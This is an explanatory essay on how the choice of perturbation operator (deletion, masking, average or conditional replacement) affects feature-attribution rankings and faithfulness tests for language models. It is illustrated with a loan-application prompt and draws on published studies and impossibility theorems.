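For the instruction-tuned model, only the editors kept most inputs within the normal range for all three attribution methods; deletion did so for two. The figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh read them as resilience to damaged text, but they also cite evidence that fine-tuning erodes a model's general knowledge of language, which could make the model worse at distinguishing odd text from ordinary text. The measure also shows how surprising a text is to the model, which may not match how erratic the model's answers are.

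The choice of replacement affected which attribution method seemed most faithful. With the fine-tuned model, all seven replacements (three editors and four simpler operators) gave similar rankings of the attribution methods. With the instruction-tuned model, the three editors' rankings still agreed, but those of the four simpler operators agreed poorly. The editors' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three were trained the same way for the same task and would tend to share any bias.

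An editor can also add information. If we ask it to turn an approval into "decline", it can write "£9,000" in the income field, much as contrast substitution would. The test therefore measures how easily someone could reverse the decision by rewriting the chosen fields. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn that an editor may reverse it by exploiting the model's shortcuts.

### Restoring what the analyst removed

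A replacement chosen only to fit the surrounding text has a different weakness. It can restore the information that was removed, and a language model that is better at filling gaps will restore more of it. Suppose an application says "Employment length: 6 years" and later "Same employer for the past six years". If the analyst blanks the first figure and uses a language model to fill the gap, the model will nearly always write "6 years". Employment length then scores close to zero, however much the lender's model relies on it.

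The analyst can forbid the original value, but every other value contradicts the second line, so the application is no longer natural. This objection is much weaker for a field such as loan purpose, which the rest of the form hardly predicts. Several purposes would be plausible, and most of them differ from the original.

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) tried to solve both problems for components inside a model, such as attention heads. They distinguish two ways a replacement can damage the output. It can delete information about the input, or it can "spoof" the model by inserting false information, which makes the model process the input as if it were a different one or gives the model contradictory signals.

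A replacement chosen without reference to the input cannot give any of the deleted information back. If two such replacements do different amounts of damage, Li and Janson attribute the extra damage to spoofing. They therefore use the constant that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(M(X; a),\, M(X))\big],$$

where $M(X; a)$ is the output with the component set to $a$, and $L$ measures how far it is from the original output. No random replacement that ignores the input can do better, because its expected damage is an average over constants, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

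Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 small, with sentences that the model completes with one of two names. For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant did 11% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33% as much as using its average value, and 18% as much as using its value from another input. Most of the apparent importance under the usual operators was therefore spoofing, by their definition. The ranking of components changed too. They compared each operator's ranking with one from a hand-designed operator that changes only the names in a sentence. The rank correlation was 0.91 for the best constant, 0.83 for the average and 0.59 for zero.

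This is a good argument against zero as the default inside GPT-2 small. It is less persuasive as an argument that one operator is best everywhere, because the best constant is still a reference value. In the linear loan model, if damage is measured by squared error, the best constant for each field is its population average. Li and Janson's method removes unnecessary damage but still compares each applicant with a typical one, so the applicant with an ordinary income and an unusually long job history would still have employment ranked first, even though the model gives income three times the weight.

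### Training the model on altered inputs

If a model responds arbitrarily to masks because it has never seen them, developers can train it on masks. Hase and colleagues added an altered copy of every training example, keeping the original label and a random 5% to 50% of the tokens. This counterfactual training lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. For BERT on SNLI, it raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between operators. Training can therefore make several operators work well, but it doesn't show that one of them was right for the original model. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also uses fine-tuning to reduce the out-of-distribution problem when testing explanations, and reports better results than earlier tests on several types of data.

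One objection is that the retrained model is not the one the bank uses. Hase and colleagues found that the difference can be large. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, they searched for the tokens whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. A random search found sets that lowered confidence by an average of 55.8 points in the ordinary model but only 31.6 in the retrained one.

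Hase and colleagues conclude that unnatural inputs had inflated the first figure, but the comparison can't distinguish this from another possible explanation. Training on fragments may teach a model to use clues that it previously ignored, so that it performs better when the main clue is missing. Both figures would then be correct, each for its own model, and the retrained model's scores would mislead anyone who wanted to understand the original. Hase and colleagues themselves raise this objection to EVAL-X, a method that trains a separate model just to evaluate explanations.

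The objection doesn't apply when the retrained model is the one deployed. A bank that fine-tunes its own model can include masked applications in the training data, check that accuracy holds up, and deploy that version. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose including masks in a model's original training. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring randomly masked tokens. To measure a token's importance, they replace it with the same mask used in training. They report that the model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is a company's assessment of its own model, but it suggests that training with masks need not ruin performance. A bank that rents a closed model can't retrain it,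 so neither option helps.

Training on masks also determines what the score measures. A model that learns perfectly to answer from incomplete text gives the average answer over the values that the rest of the text makes likely, which amounts to conditional filling-in. Fields that repeat information found elsewhere in the text will therefore get low scores, even if the model has learned to handle masks perfectly.

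### Planting a feature that decides the answer

An analyst can create a case in which the most important feature is known. For example, the loan prompt could include a reference number and an instruction to decline every application whose number ends in 7. After checking that changing the final digit to or from 7 always changes the decision, the analyst ranks the fields with each operator. Any operator that doesn't rank the reference number first has missed the feature that determines the decision.

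Bastings and colleagues (2022) proposed a protocol for text classifiers based on shortcuts of this kind. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite that work to support the claim that the trustworthiness of explanations depends on both the task and the model, which counts against any one operator being best in all cases.

Which operator works best can also depend on the scoring rule. In Jumelet and Zuidema's toy networks, replacements from valid strings worked best for removing a pair of symbols, while replacements from invalid strings worked best for keeping only one pair, even though the planted rule was the same in both cases.

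A planted rule can also be a poor match for what an operator measures. If the planted rule is the earlier £25,000 income threshold, income alone decides the outcome, but inserting the average income gives income a score of zero, the same as every irrelevant field. Contrast substitution ranks income first because £9,000 is below the threshold. This is a good reason not to use average values to find the deciding field, but it doesn't make the score wrong as a measure of whether a typical income would have changed the decision.

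An operator that ranks a planted cue correctly may not do as well on ordinary prompts. A typical planted cue is short, appears once and decides the answer completely, while the fields in a real application overlap and each shift the decision a little. Analysts can plant more realistic cues, but this makes the correct ranking less certain. If a prompt states the same fact twice, for instance, each copy might deserve half the credit, or none, because the model could rely on the other copy.

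Planted cues are therefore better at exposing bad operators than at identifying the best one. If an operator can't detect a simple cue that decides every answer, there is little reason to trust it on the same model with the same scoring rule. Detecting the cue is only weak evidence that an operator is good, because the test is easy.

### Scoring rankings with another perturbation test

Another approach is to remove the top-ranked features and measure how much the output changes, on the assumption that a larger change means a better ranking. This is circular if the test uses the same operator that produced the ranking, as the linear loan model shows. The table shows how far the applicant's score falls when the test replaces each ranking's top field.

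| Operator behind the ranking | Top field | Fall when zero replaces it | Fall when the average replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Income | 3 | 0.3 |
| Average | Employment | 1 | 1 |

A ranking has an advantage in a test that uses its own operator. With leave-one-out scores, it is guaranteed to win when the test removes only the top-ranked feature, because that feature is by definition the one with the largest effect under that operator. When the test removes several features, interactions between them can break the guarantee, but the ranking still has an advantage.

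Hase and colleagues' experiments show how much a method can gain from optimizing the test itself. Their random search tried many random sets of tokens, scored each with the same measure later used to evaluate it, and kept the best. It beat LIME in nine of ten comparisons on how well the kept tokens preserved the model's confidence, by up to 21.5 points. Their own search method did better still. On Evidence Inference, a dataset of questions about documents, it found fragments that made the model about 20 points more confident in its answer than the full text did, both with and without counterfactual training. But the model did not necessarily rely on those fragments when reading the whole document.

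Using a different operator for the test avoids the circularity, but someone then has to justify choosing that operator. In the table, testing with zero favours income and testing with the average favours employment, so neither test can show which ranking is right.

### Controlling how much information a test keeps

A test can also favour a method because that method's scores keep more of the prompt in place. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify this problem in tests that keep each token with a probability equal to its importance score. Suppose two methods rank the six loan fields in the same order, but one method's scores add up to 3.9 and the other's to 1.2. On average, the test will keep about four fields for the first method and about one for the second, so the first will probably preserve the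 decision better even though the rankings are identical.

In one of Huang and Chan's tests, which used long film reviews and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, random scores kept an average of 80 words, while attention and four gradient-based methods kept 17 to 21. On the test of how well the kept words preserved the output, random scores reached 0.132, compared with 0.052 to 0.089 for those five methods. Only Huang and Chan's own method scored higher, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

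Their correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ tokens:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

This leaves the ranking unchanged. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results. In the combined results, averaged over five datasets, random scores came last on the test of keeping important words, for both Llama and a Mistral model. On the test of removing important words, random scores beat three of the eight real methods with one model and two with the other.

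The correction removes an unfair advantage, but it equalizes only the number of words, which can still carry different amounts of information. Keeping "terrible" reveals more about a film review than keeping "the". All the tests also replace missing tokens with zero embeddings, and Huang and Chan acknowledge that the resulting inputs may differ from natural text. Their work therefore makes comparisons of attribution methods under one operator fairer, but it doesn't show that zero embeddings are a better operator than deletion or replacement.

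### Do mask tokens avoid artefacts?

Some recent work still treats mask tokens as a neutral choice for language models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, masked combinations of words in 50 open-source models to study why small changes in a prompt's format affect the output. They state in an appendix that a mask removes a word's meaning without creating out-of-distribution artefacts, but they give no measurements there to support this.

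The claim is most plausible for encoders such as BERT, which learned to process masks and performed relatively well with them in the accuracy test. But even for encoders, Hase and colleagues count a mask as out of distribution if the model did not see it during fine-tuning. For autoregressive models, the evidence is against the claim. Masks made 93% to 98% of the film reviews out of distribution for instruction-tuned Gemma. In the ICE study, attention explanations of GPT-2 were better than random under deletion but far worse than random under "unknown" and padding tokens.

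Some of the instability that Qin and colleagues found in the effects of word groups may come from the masking operator. To calculate the joint effect of a group of words, they add and subtract the model's outputs for every possible way of masking the group, which requires 1,024 outputs for a group of ten words. If each output shifted independently by a similar amount when the prompt's format changed, the combined shift would typically be 32 times as large as a single one. Qin and colleagues report that the effects of large groups are the least stable, and that larger or fine-tuned models are barely more stable. Erratic responses to masks could produce the same pattern.

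### Marginal or conditional replacement

Researchers who work with tabular data have long disagreed about whether replacement values should come from the whole population or from people with similar records. Borgonovo and colleagues reject unrestricted draws from the whole population because they create records that no real person could have. In one of their alternatives, the analyst predicts a feature from the others, keeps the predicted part and shuffles only the remainder. The values are first converted to a normal scale, which keeps the new values within the range seen in the data. Another alternative moves a value only to the edges of a narrow interval around it, so the altered record stays close to the real one.

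The case for drawing from the whole population is that the score then shows whether the model uses the feature at all. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of importance is zero only if the model's output does not depend on the feature. Conditional importance has no such guarantee. If the rest of the form predicts postcode perfectly, conditional replacement always puts the original postcode back, so postcode scores zero and an auditor would miss discrimination by area, even if the model bases every decision on postcode.

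Conditional filling-in can also give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose the model uses only income, and approves applicants who earn £18,000 with probability 0.50 and those who earn £42,000 with probability 0.90. Our applicant earns £42,000. Half of all applicants earn each amount, but in our applicant's postcode 75% earn £42,000. With both fields missing, the average probability is 0.70. Restoring only the postcode makes the higher income more likely and raises the average to 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.80.

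| Scoring rule | Postcode, conditional | Postcode, marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| Keep-only | 0.10 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.05 | 0 |

A score of 0.10 is reasonable as a measure of how much the postcode helps someone predict the decision, but misleading if the question is whether the model reads the postcode. Marginal replacement gives the right answer to that second question here, but it can also report a large effect that occurs only for impossible applicants, such as those in the earlier example whose age contradicts their employment length.

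Both sides' criticisms are therefore correct. An auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcode at all should start with marginal replacement, then check whether the effect persists when the new postcodes fit the rest of the form. Someone who wants to know what the postcode adds for realistic applicants needs conditional replacement. Conditional replacement is harder to carry out for a language model because the replacement values usually come from another language model, and the applicants it generates may not resemble the bank's customers.

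### Which operators can be ruled out

The evidence supports some exclusions, but they depend on the type of model.

| Type of model | Operators to avoid | Reasonable candidates |
|---|---|---|
| BERT without retraining | Zero embeddings | Mask tokens, blocked attention |
| Instruction-tuned autoregressive model | Mask and unknown tokens; blocked attention and deletion of single tokens need checking first | Deletion of whole fields, average values, values from other records, model-written values |
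| Model deployed after training on masks | Any mask that differs from the one used in training | The mask used in training, for conditional questions |

The evidence for excluding some operators on instruction-tuned models comes mainly from one small Gemma model and from film reviews with individual tokens removed. A larger model may handle a mask or a missing word better. Deleting a whole line from a form is less disruptive than deleting a word from a sentence, so the high figures for deletion may not apply to the loan prompt. An analyst can check a marker on the model being studied by trying different wordings, adding the marker without removing anything, and planting a simple cue to see whether the operator detects it.

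None of the four arguments shows that one operator is always better for the loan prompt. Deleting a line, inserting an average and substituting another applicant's value can all produce readable applications. A bank deciding whether to drop postcode from its form should delete the line. If it wants to know whether an otherwise identical applicant from another area would get a different decision, it should substitute another postcode.

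## Can one ranking be taken as the model's reliance on its inputs?

Suppose an auditor deletes each line of the loan application in turn and finds that income has the largest effect and postcode the smallest. The auditor then reports that the model relies most on income and least on postcode. The measurements describe what happened when someone deleted six lines, but the report makes a claim about the model. Getting from one to the other takes four premises:

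1. The output depends on each field to some definite degree.
2. Perturbing a field measures that degree.
3. The degree is the same whichever operator the analyst uses.
4. The degrees put the fields in one complete order.

### Where the premises fail

In an additive model, the output is a sum of separate contributions from the fields, so each field has a definite degree of influence. When fields interact, a field's influence depends on which others are present. For instance, when income and employment length were redundant, deleting income affected the output only if employment length was also absent. A Shapley value averages such effects, which gives a useful summary but doesn't measure a quantity inside the model.

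Perturbation is better at showing that the output depends on something than at showing that it doesn't. If altering the prompt changes the output more than rerunning the same prompt does, the output depends on something the analyst altered, though this may be the prompt's length or the wording of a marker. If the output stays the same, the test shows only that this particular change had no effect. For example, giving our applicant an average income may not change the output because that income is still above the £25,000 threshold. The second premise holds when the analyst changes only the field's content, the model handles the altered prompt normally, and the question is about that change.

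The choice of operator can change the ranking even for simple models. In the linear model with weights of 3 and 1, replacing values with zero ranked income first, and replacing them with averages ranked employment first. The order can also reverse for yes-or-no fields, even though each has only one other value. Suppose an additive model's output changes by 0.40 when the answer to "Has a guarantor" switches and by 0.20 when the answer to "Owns a home" switches. If 10% of other applicants differ from ours on the first answer and 50% on the second, replacing each answer with a randomly chosen applicant's gives average changes of 0.04 and 0.10, so home ownership now ranks first. The order of two fields doesn't depend on the operator when the operators insert nearly the same thing, or when one field has the larger effect under every replacement the analyst would consider.

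Exact scores from a single perturbation operator always give a complete ranking, apart from ties. Noise in real scores can leave the order of some pairs of features unresolved, as it did for the top feature in more than a quarter of the German Credit inputs. When several operators are used, some pairs may have no consistent order across them.

For a language model reading an ordinary form, the weakest premise is therefore that how much the model relies on each input stays the same across perturbation methods. An analyst can avoid this premise by defining reliance relative to a particular perturbation method.

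### Three definitions of reliance

Defined most narrowly, a model's reliance on an input is how much a specific change to that input changes the output. For example, the model's reliance on income with respect to deletion is how much deleting the income line changes the output. Under this definition, an importance score measures reliance directly, apart from noise, but there is a different kind of reliance for each kind of change. The claim "the model relies on income more than on debt" is therefore incomplete without a named change.

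A broader definition concerns accuracy. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a model's reliance on a feature as the ratio of its expected loss after the feature has been scrambled to its ordinary expected loss:

$$MR(f) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f,\,(Y^{(b)}, X_1^{(a)}, X_2^{(b)})\big)}{\mathbb{E}\,L\big(f,\,(Y, X_1, X_2)\big)}.$$

$X_1$ is the feature, $X_2$ is everything else on the form, $Y$ is the true outcome, and $L$ is the loss, a measure of error. In the numerator, the feature comes from one randomly chosen person, $a$, and everything else from another, $b$. If a lender's model wrongly predicts repayment for 10% of applicants, and for 25% after incomes are swapped between applicants, its reliance on income is 2.5. A value of 1 means no reliance. The value can fall below 1 if, for example, the model treats a bad sign as a good one,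 so that scrambling the feature reduces the error.

This definition still depends on a choice of operator, because it specifies that values are shuffled freely between records. Fisher and colleagues also describe a conditional version. Both versions describe a whole population, require data on who repaid, and can miss effects on individuals. Suppose that swapping postcodes changes the decision for 10% of applicants, correcting half of those decisions and making the other half wrong. The error rate stays the same, so the model's reliance on postcode is 1, the same value as if no decisions had changed.

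Fisher and colleagues point out that removing a feature and retraining compares two models, so it doesn't show how much either one relies on the feature. For example, a bank's current model might use postcode heavily, yet a model retrained without postcode might be just as accurate because it learns to use other fields instead.

The third definition is use within the model's computation. Madsen and colleagues include such a condition, which they call nativeness, in their definition of an inherently interpretable model. It requires the variables that receive credit to be part of the computation that produces the output. This excludes explanations that rely only on a probe, a small classifier trained to read information from a model's internal states. A probe might recover the applicant's postcode from those states even if the model never uses it. But nativeness is a weak condition for prompt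 features, since a language model processes every token of the postcode whether or not the postcode affects the answer. To find out whether it does, the analyst still has to intervene, for example by blocking attention to the postcode, which requires choosing an operator.

### Faithfulness relative to a set of interventions

Madsen and colleagues also define faithfulness in a way that states this dependence openly. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a particular model, a set of interventions and a tolerance $\xi$, and it has to meet two conditions. The agreement condition requires the scores to predict the effects of the interventions to within the tolerance:

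$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi,$$

where $\Delta \ell$ is the observed change in the model's raw score for the output, and $\hat{\Delta} \ell$ is the change that the attribution scores imply. The validity condition requires the interventions to produce states that the model's training included or explicitly prepared it for.

Leave-one-out scores automatically meet the agreement condition if the set contains only the changes that produced them. The condition tests the scores only when the set includes other changes, such as deleting two lines together. In the earlier example, deleting both income and employment length lowers the probability of "approve" by 0.60, even though each field scores zero, which implies that deleting both should have no effect. With a tolerance of 0.05 on the probability scale, the scores are therefore faithful when the set contains only single deletions,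 but not when it also includes pairs.

Validity is hard to establish for a rented model because customers rarely know what it was trained on. The condition may also be too strict, since a model could respond sensibly to a kind of blank form it never saw in training. Even so, the definition helps explain conflicting results, because a ranking can be faithful for deletion and unfaithful for substitution without either finding being wrong.

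### Disagreement between criteria

Tests of faithfulness conflict in a similar way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define two criteria as rank-non-equivalent if, for some model, input and pair of explanations, each criterion prefers a different explanation. In symbols, where $e \succ_F e'$ means that criterion $F$ scores $e$ as more faithful than $e'$, there must be a case in which

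$$e \succ_F e' \quad \text{and} \quad e' \succ_{F'} e.$$

They prove this for each pair of three established criteria. Two of these, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, come from the ERASER benchmark. Comprehensiveness scores features higher the more the model's score drops when they are removed, and sufficiency scores them higher the better they preserve the model's score when only they are kept.

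Suppose the probability of "approve" is 0.90 for the full form. It falls to 0.50 without income and 0.70 without debt, and it is 0.30 with only income and 0.60 with only debt. Income then ranks higher on comprehensiveness because removing it lowers the probability more, while debt ranks higher on sufficiency because debt alone keeps the probability closer to 0.90. The definition requires only one such case, so meeting it doesn't show how often the criteria conflict in practice.

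To find where eight criteria differ, Shanklin and colleagues describe each one by which altered inputs it compares with the original, what it counts as a good result for each comparison, and how it combines those results. They conclude that most of the disagreement arises because the meaning of an explanation is left open, not because of measurement error. A list of important fields could mean that the decision depends on those fields or that those fields are enough to produce it, and each reading needs a different test.

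Two perturbation operators may likewise produce different rankings because one introduces an artefact or because they measure different things. Shanklin and colleagues leave open which explanation applies to differences caused by the choice of reference value, and suggest that it may depend on the setting and the method.

### Is importance always relative to a contrast?

US consumer credit rules illustrate Sarpong and Commey's view that an attribution depends on the comparison behind it. A creditor that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the official guidance gives two example methods for finding them. With both methods, the creditor looks for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. The first uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the second uses the average of all applicants.

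The two methods can give different answers. Suppose an applicant gets 10 points for income and 20 for debt, where more points are better.

| Comparison group | Average for income | Average for debt | Applicant's shortfall on income | Applicant's shortfall on debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants near the passing score | 14 | 26 | 4 | 6 |
| All applicants | 22 | 27 | 12 | 7 |

Debt is the main reason by the first method and income by the second. The guidance accepts both, and the scorecard hasn't changed.

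The view is right about degrees of importance, but some statements about a model's inputs do not depend on a particular contrast. "The model ignores postcode" means that no change of postcode would alter the output on any form. One ordinary form on which a different postcode changes the decision refutes this, whichever operator produced the form. Proving it by testing would require testing every possible form. The weights in the linear model do not depend on a contrast either, although comparing them requires a choice of units. Measuring income in pence instead of pounds would divide its weight by 100 without changing any decision.

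### Is agreement between operators evidence of reliance?

If operators with different faults give the same order, those faults are less likely to explain it. Suppose two operators each put a pair of fields in the wrong order for the question at hand 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 6% of the time (0.04/0.68). If they always make the same errors, they are still wrong 20% of the time when they agree.

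Different operators can produce the same error when importance is scored by replacing one input at a time. Shanklin and colleagues describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is adverse. When both are adverse, replacing only one leaves the penalty in place. Both factors would therefore score zero whether the non-adverse replacement is an average, another applicant's value or one written by a language model, although together they could account for the entire refusal. Replacing both factors at once would reveal the error, but adding a fourth operator would not.

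Two perturbation operators can also produce similar rankings because the operators themselves are nearly the same, which may have been true of the two mask tokens used for GPT-2. Agreement between deletion and substitution is therefore better evidence that a ranking reflects the model's reliance on its inputs than agreement between two mask tokens.

Stability alone is even weaker evidence. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures an explanation's stability with the index $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation after small, harmless changes to the input, the model or the data. A program that returned the same six scores for every application would have a $\Delta$ of zero and a perfect index of 1 under small input changes, even if it never ran the model. Sengupta and colleagues accordingly present the index as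 a complement to tests of faithfulness, not a replacement.

### Should the operator match the expected use?

On this view, the right operator is the change that the explanation's reader has in mind. Shanklin and colleagues test a version of this view on a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in a refusal notice. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in their scores among groups of features.

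The notice should explain why the bank refused the applicant instead of approving them, and help them see where they fell short. Shanklin and colleagues argue that this purpose favours a reference close to the approval boundary. The bank's researchers allow such a reference, but their example uses a profile at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature. That comparison could attribute most of the refusal to a feature on which the applicant already meets the standard for approval.

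The purpose is less helpful in deciding how the notice should treat interactions. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization (the share of available credit in use) raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Past delinquency independently raises the log-odds by 3, and recent credit inquiries independently raise them by 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Effect of correcting it alone |
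|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice that gives two reasons chosen by Shapley value would list delinquency and inquiries. But if the utilization figure were a clerical error, correcting it would help the applicant more than correcting either of those, and the applicant would have no reason from the notice to check it. This favours scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone. In the case of the either/or penalty, however, that method gives both responsible factors a score of zero. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the notice's purpose provides competing considerations here rather than a rule for choosing between the scores.

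Some uses also involve no expected change to the input. An auditor may only want to know whether a model uses postcode at all, and any change to the postcode that leaves an ordinary form and affects the output will show that it does. When someone plans to act on the answer, matching the perturbation to the use is still the best starting point, because it measures the effect of what they plan to do.

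### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The most pessimistic position is that attribution scores cannot support the conclusions people draw from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence, proving a result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

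The proof concerns whether a user can infer from such a score how the model responds to changes near the actual input, such as whether a slightly higher income would help. It assumes that the feature can take a range of values around the actual one and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. It also assumes that the model could be any member of a class rich enough that any behaviour near the input can occur alongside simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

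Under these assumptions, any rule for reading the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

in the worst case over models. A rule that detects a behaviour at least 70% of the time in every model that has it must therefore raise a false alarm at least 70% of the time in some model that doesn't. Flipping a weighted coin would do as well.

Two invented lenders show how this happens. Both use only income. Half of the baseline applicants earn £20,000 and the other half earn £60,000. The table gives the probability of "approve".

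| Income | Lender 1 | Lender 2 |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| £42,000 (our applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| £44,000 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| £60,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The baseline average is 0.40 for both lenders, so income scores 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 for both. A £2,000 raise would help our applicant with Lender 1 and make no difference with Lender 2. The scores don't reflect this difference because they depend on how the lenders treat people who earn £20,000 or £60,000, and the applicant is asking about £44,000.

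The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets, including one of credit approvals, and three image datasets. They checked how well each method could tell whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing in many other cases.

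The theorem leaves out several cases. If the model is known to be linear, most methods describe it correctly. Gradients are reliable for small enough changes. The proof covers continuous features, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete ones with more than a few values, but a field that is either present or deleted has only two. The theorem also doesn't cover leave-one-out scores, because they are not complete. They can still have the same problem, since replacing our applicant's income with one drawn from the baseline also gives 0.20 for both lenders. A leave-one-out score is safe to use only for the change that produced it.

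The theorem also doesn't apply to the method in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), but for a different reason. The method assigns credit to a language model's internal parts, and the paper shows that it is neither complete nor linear. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing that the method computes, so the scores have no fixed total. The method could still be unreliable, even though this theorem doesn't prove it.

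SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's requirements, and as a result a user can infer little from its scores. The theorem does not show, as Sarpong and Commey summarize it, that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements and that disagreement between methods is therefore unavoidable.

Two other impossibility results concern correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (carry nearly the same information). Equally good models can then rely on different features. If one uses income and another uses employment length, no single ranking can be faithful to both. The paper proposes averaging over many trained models and giving up a full order within each group of correlated features. A bank that asks about one deployed model does not face this problem, and the result does not directly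 concern operators.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that, for a single model, one group of correlated features is enough to make scores for individual features fail, even if the function is very simple. It recommends scoring groups of features instead. For the loan prompt, that would mean scoring income and employment length together if they prove redundant.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task and then querying the model about it directly, advice that also applies to prompts. To find out whether a £2,000 raise would help, one can change the income to £44,000 and run the model. Direct testing takes many more queries when many features can change together. In their example, it takes roughly 20,000 queries to find out whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, even assuming a limit on how fast the output can change.

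### Claiming only the pairs that every operator orders alike

An analyst who has used several operators may still want one summary. Let A, B, C and D stand for income, existing debt, employment length and age, and suppose three operators give these rankings:

- Line deletion: A B C D
- Average value: B A C D
- Another applicant's value: A C B D

Kendall's W is 0.78, which looks like strong agreement. The table checks each pair separately.

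| Pair | Line deletion | Average value | Another applicant's value | Settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B | A | No |
| A and C | A | A | A | Yes |
| A and D | A | A | A | Yes |
| B and C | B | B | C | No |
| B and D | B | B | B | Yes |
| C and D | C | C | C | Yes |

Four of the six pairs keep the same order under every operator. A ranks above C, and A, B and C all rank above D. The analyst can say that age always came last and that employment length never came first. Whether income or debt came first depends on the operator.

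Averaging the ranks would hide this. The average positions of A, B, C and D are 1.33, 2.00, 2.67 and 4.00, which gives the order A B C D. This order puts income above debt and debt above employment length, but doesn't show that each of those pairs was reversed by one operator. The gaps between the averages don't show it either. A field has an average lead of one place over another if it ranks one place higher in all three rankings, but also if it leads by three places in one ranking, leads by one in another and trails by one in the third.

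*Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) uses the same rule to combine explanations of several equally good models. It keeps only the comparisons that hold in every model, and drops any feature whose effect differs in sign between models. The resulting partial order leaves some pairs unranked. In the loan example, it allows exactly the three rankings that the operators produced. It also makes sense to drop or flag fields whose effects differ in sign between operators.

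The rule can count pairs as settled by chance. Three unrelated rankings put any given pair in the same order a quarter of the time, so on average 1.5 of six pairs would be settled. Four or more would be settled about 7% of the time, so the result above could be chance if each ranking came from a single noisy run. The analyst should therefore count a pair as settled only if its order is also reliable within each operator.

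A single unsuitable operator can also leave every pair unsettled if it reverses the ranking. The analyst should therefore rule out unsuitable operators before looking at the rankings. Otherwise, the analyst could settle almost any pair by leaving out the operator that ranks it differently.

### How to report a ranking, and what it costs

A report on the loan prompt could follow these steps:

1. Name each operator and the question it answers, such as "What if the form did not ask for income?"
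2. Use at least two operators that differ in kind, such as deleting the line and substituting another applicant's value.
3. Give the repeat-run agreement for each operator next to the agreement between them.
4. Perturb pairs of fields together to look for redundancy that single changes would miss.
5. Assert only the settled pairs, and report the others separately for each operator.

The resulting claim might read: "Income had a larger effect than postcode both when we deleted the line and when we substituted another applicant's value, but it had a larger effect than existing debt only when we deleted the line." This is narrower than the claim that the model relies most on income, but someone else can check every part of it.

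The number of model calls needed depends mainly on whether the model returns probabilities. If it does, five repeats of each fixed prompt would give a rough estimate of the rounding noise. Substitution needs more calls because each borrowed value may give a different result. If the probability of "approve" has a standard deviation of 0.20 across borrowed values, the average of 50 draws has a standard error of about 0.03.

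If the model returns only decisions, the table uses the earlier figure of 95 trials per altered prompt, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2 gap between flip rates. It adds 30 replies to the original prompt to establish the model's usual decision.

| Step | Calls with probabilities | Calls with decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 5 | 30 |
| Delete each of six lines | 30 | 570 |
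| Substitute another applicant's value in each of six fields | 300 | 570 |
| Delete each of 15 pairs of lines | 75 | 1,425 |
| Total for one applicant | 410 | 2,595 |

Measuring repeat-run agreement requires no further calls. The analyst can split each operator's results in half and compare the field rankings from the two halves, though the smaller samples will make the agreement look somewhat worse than it is.

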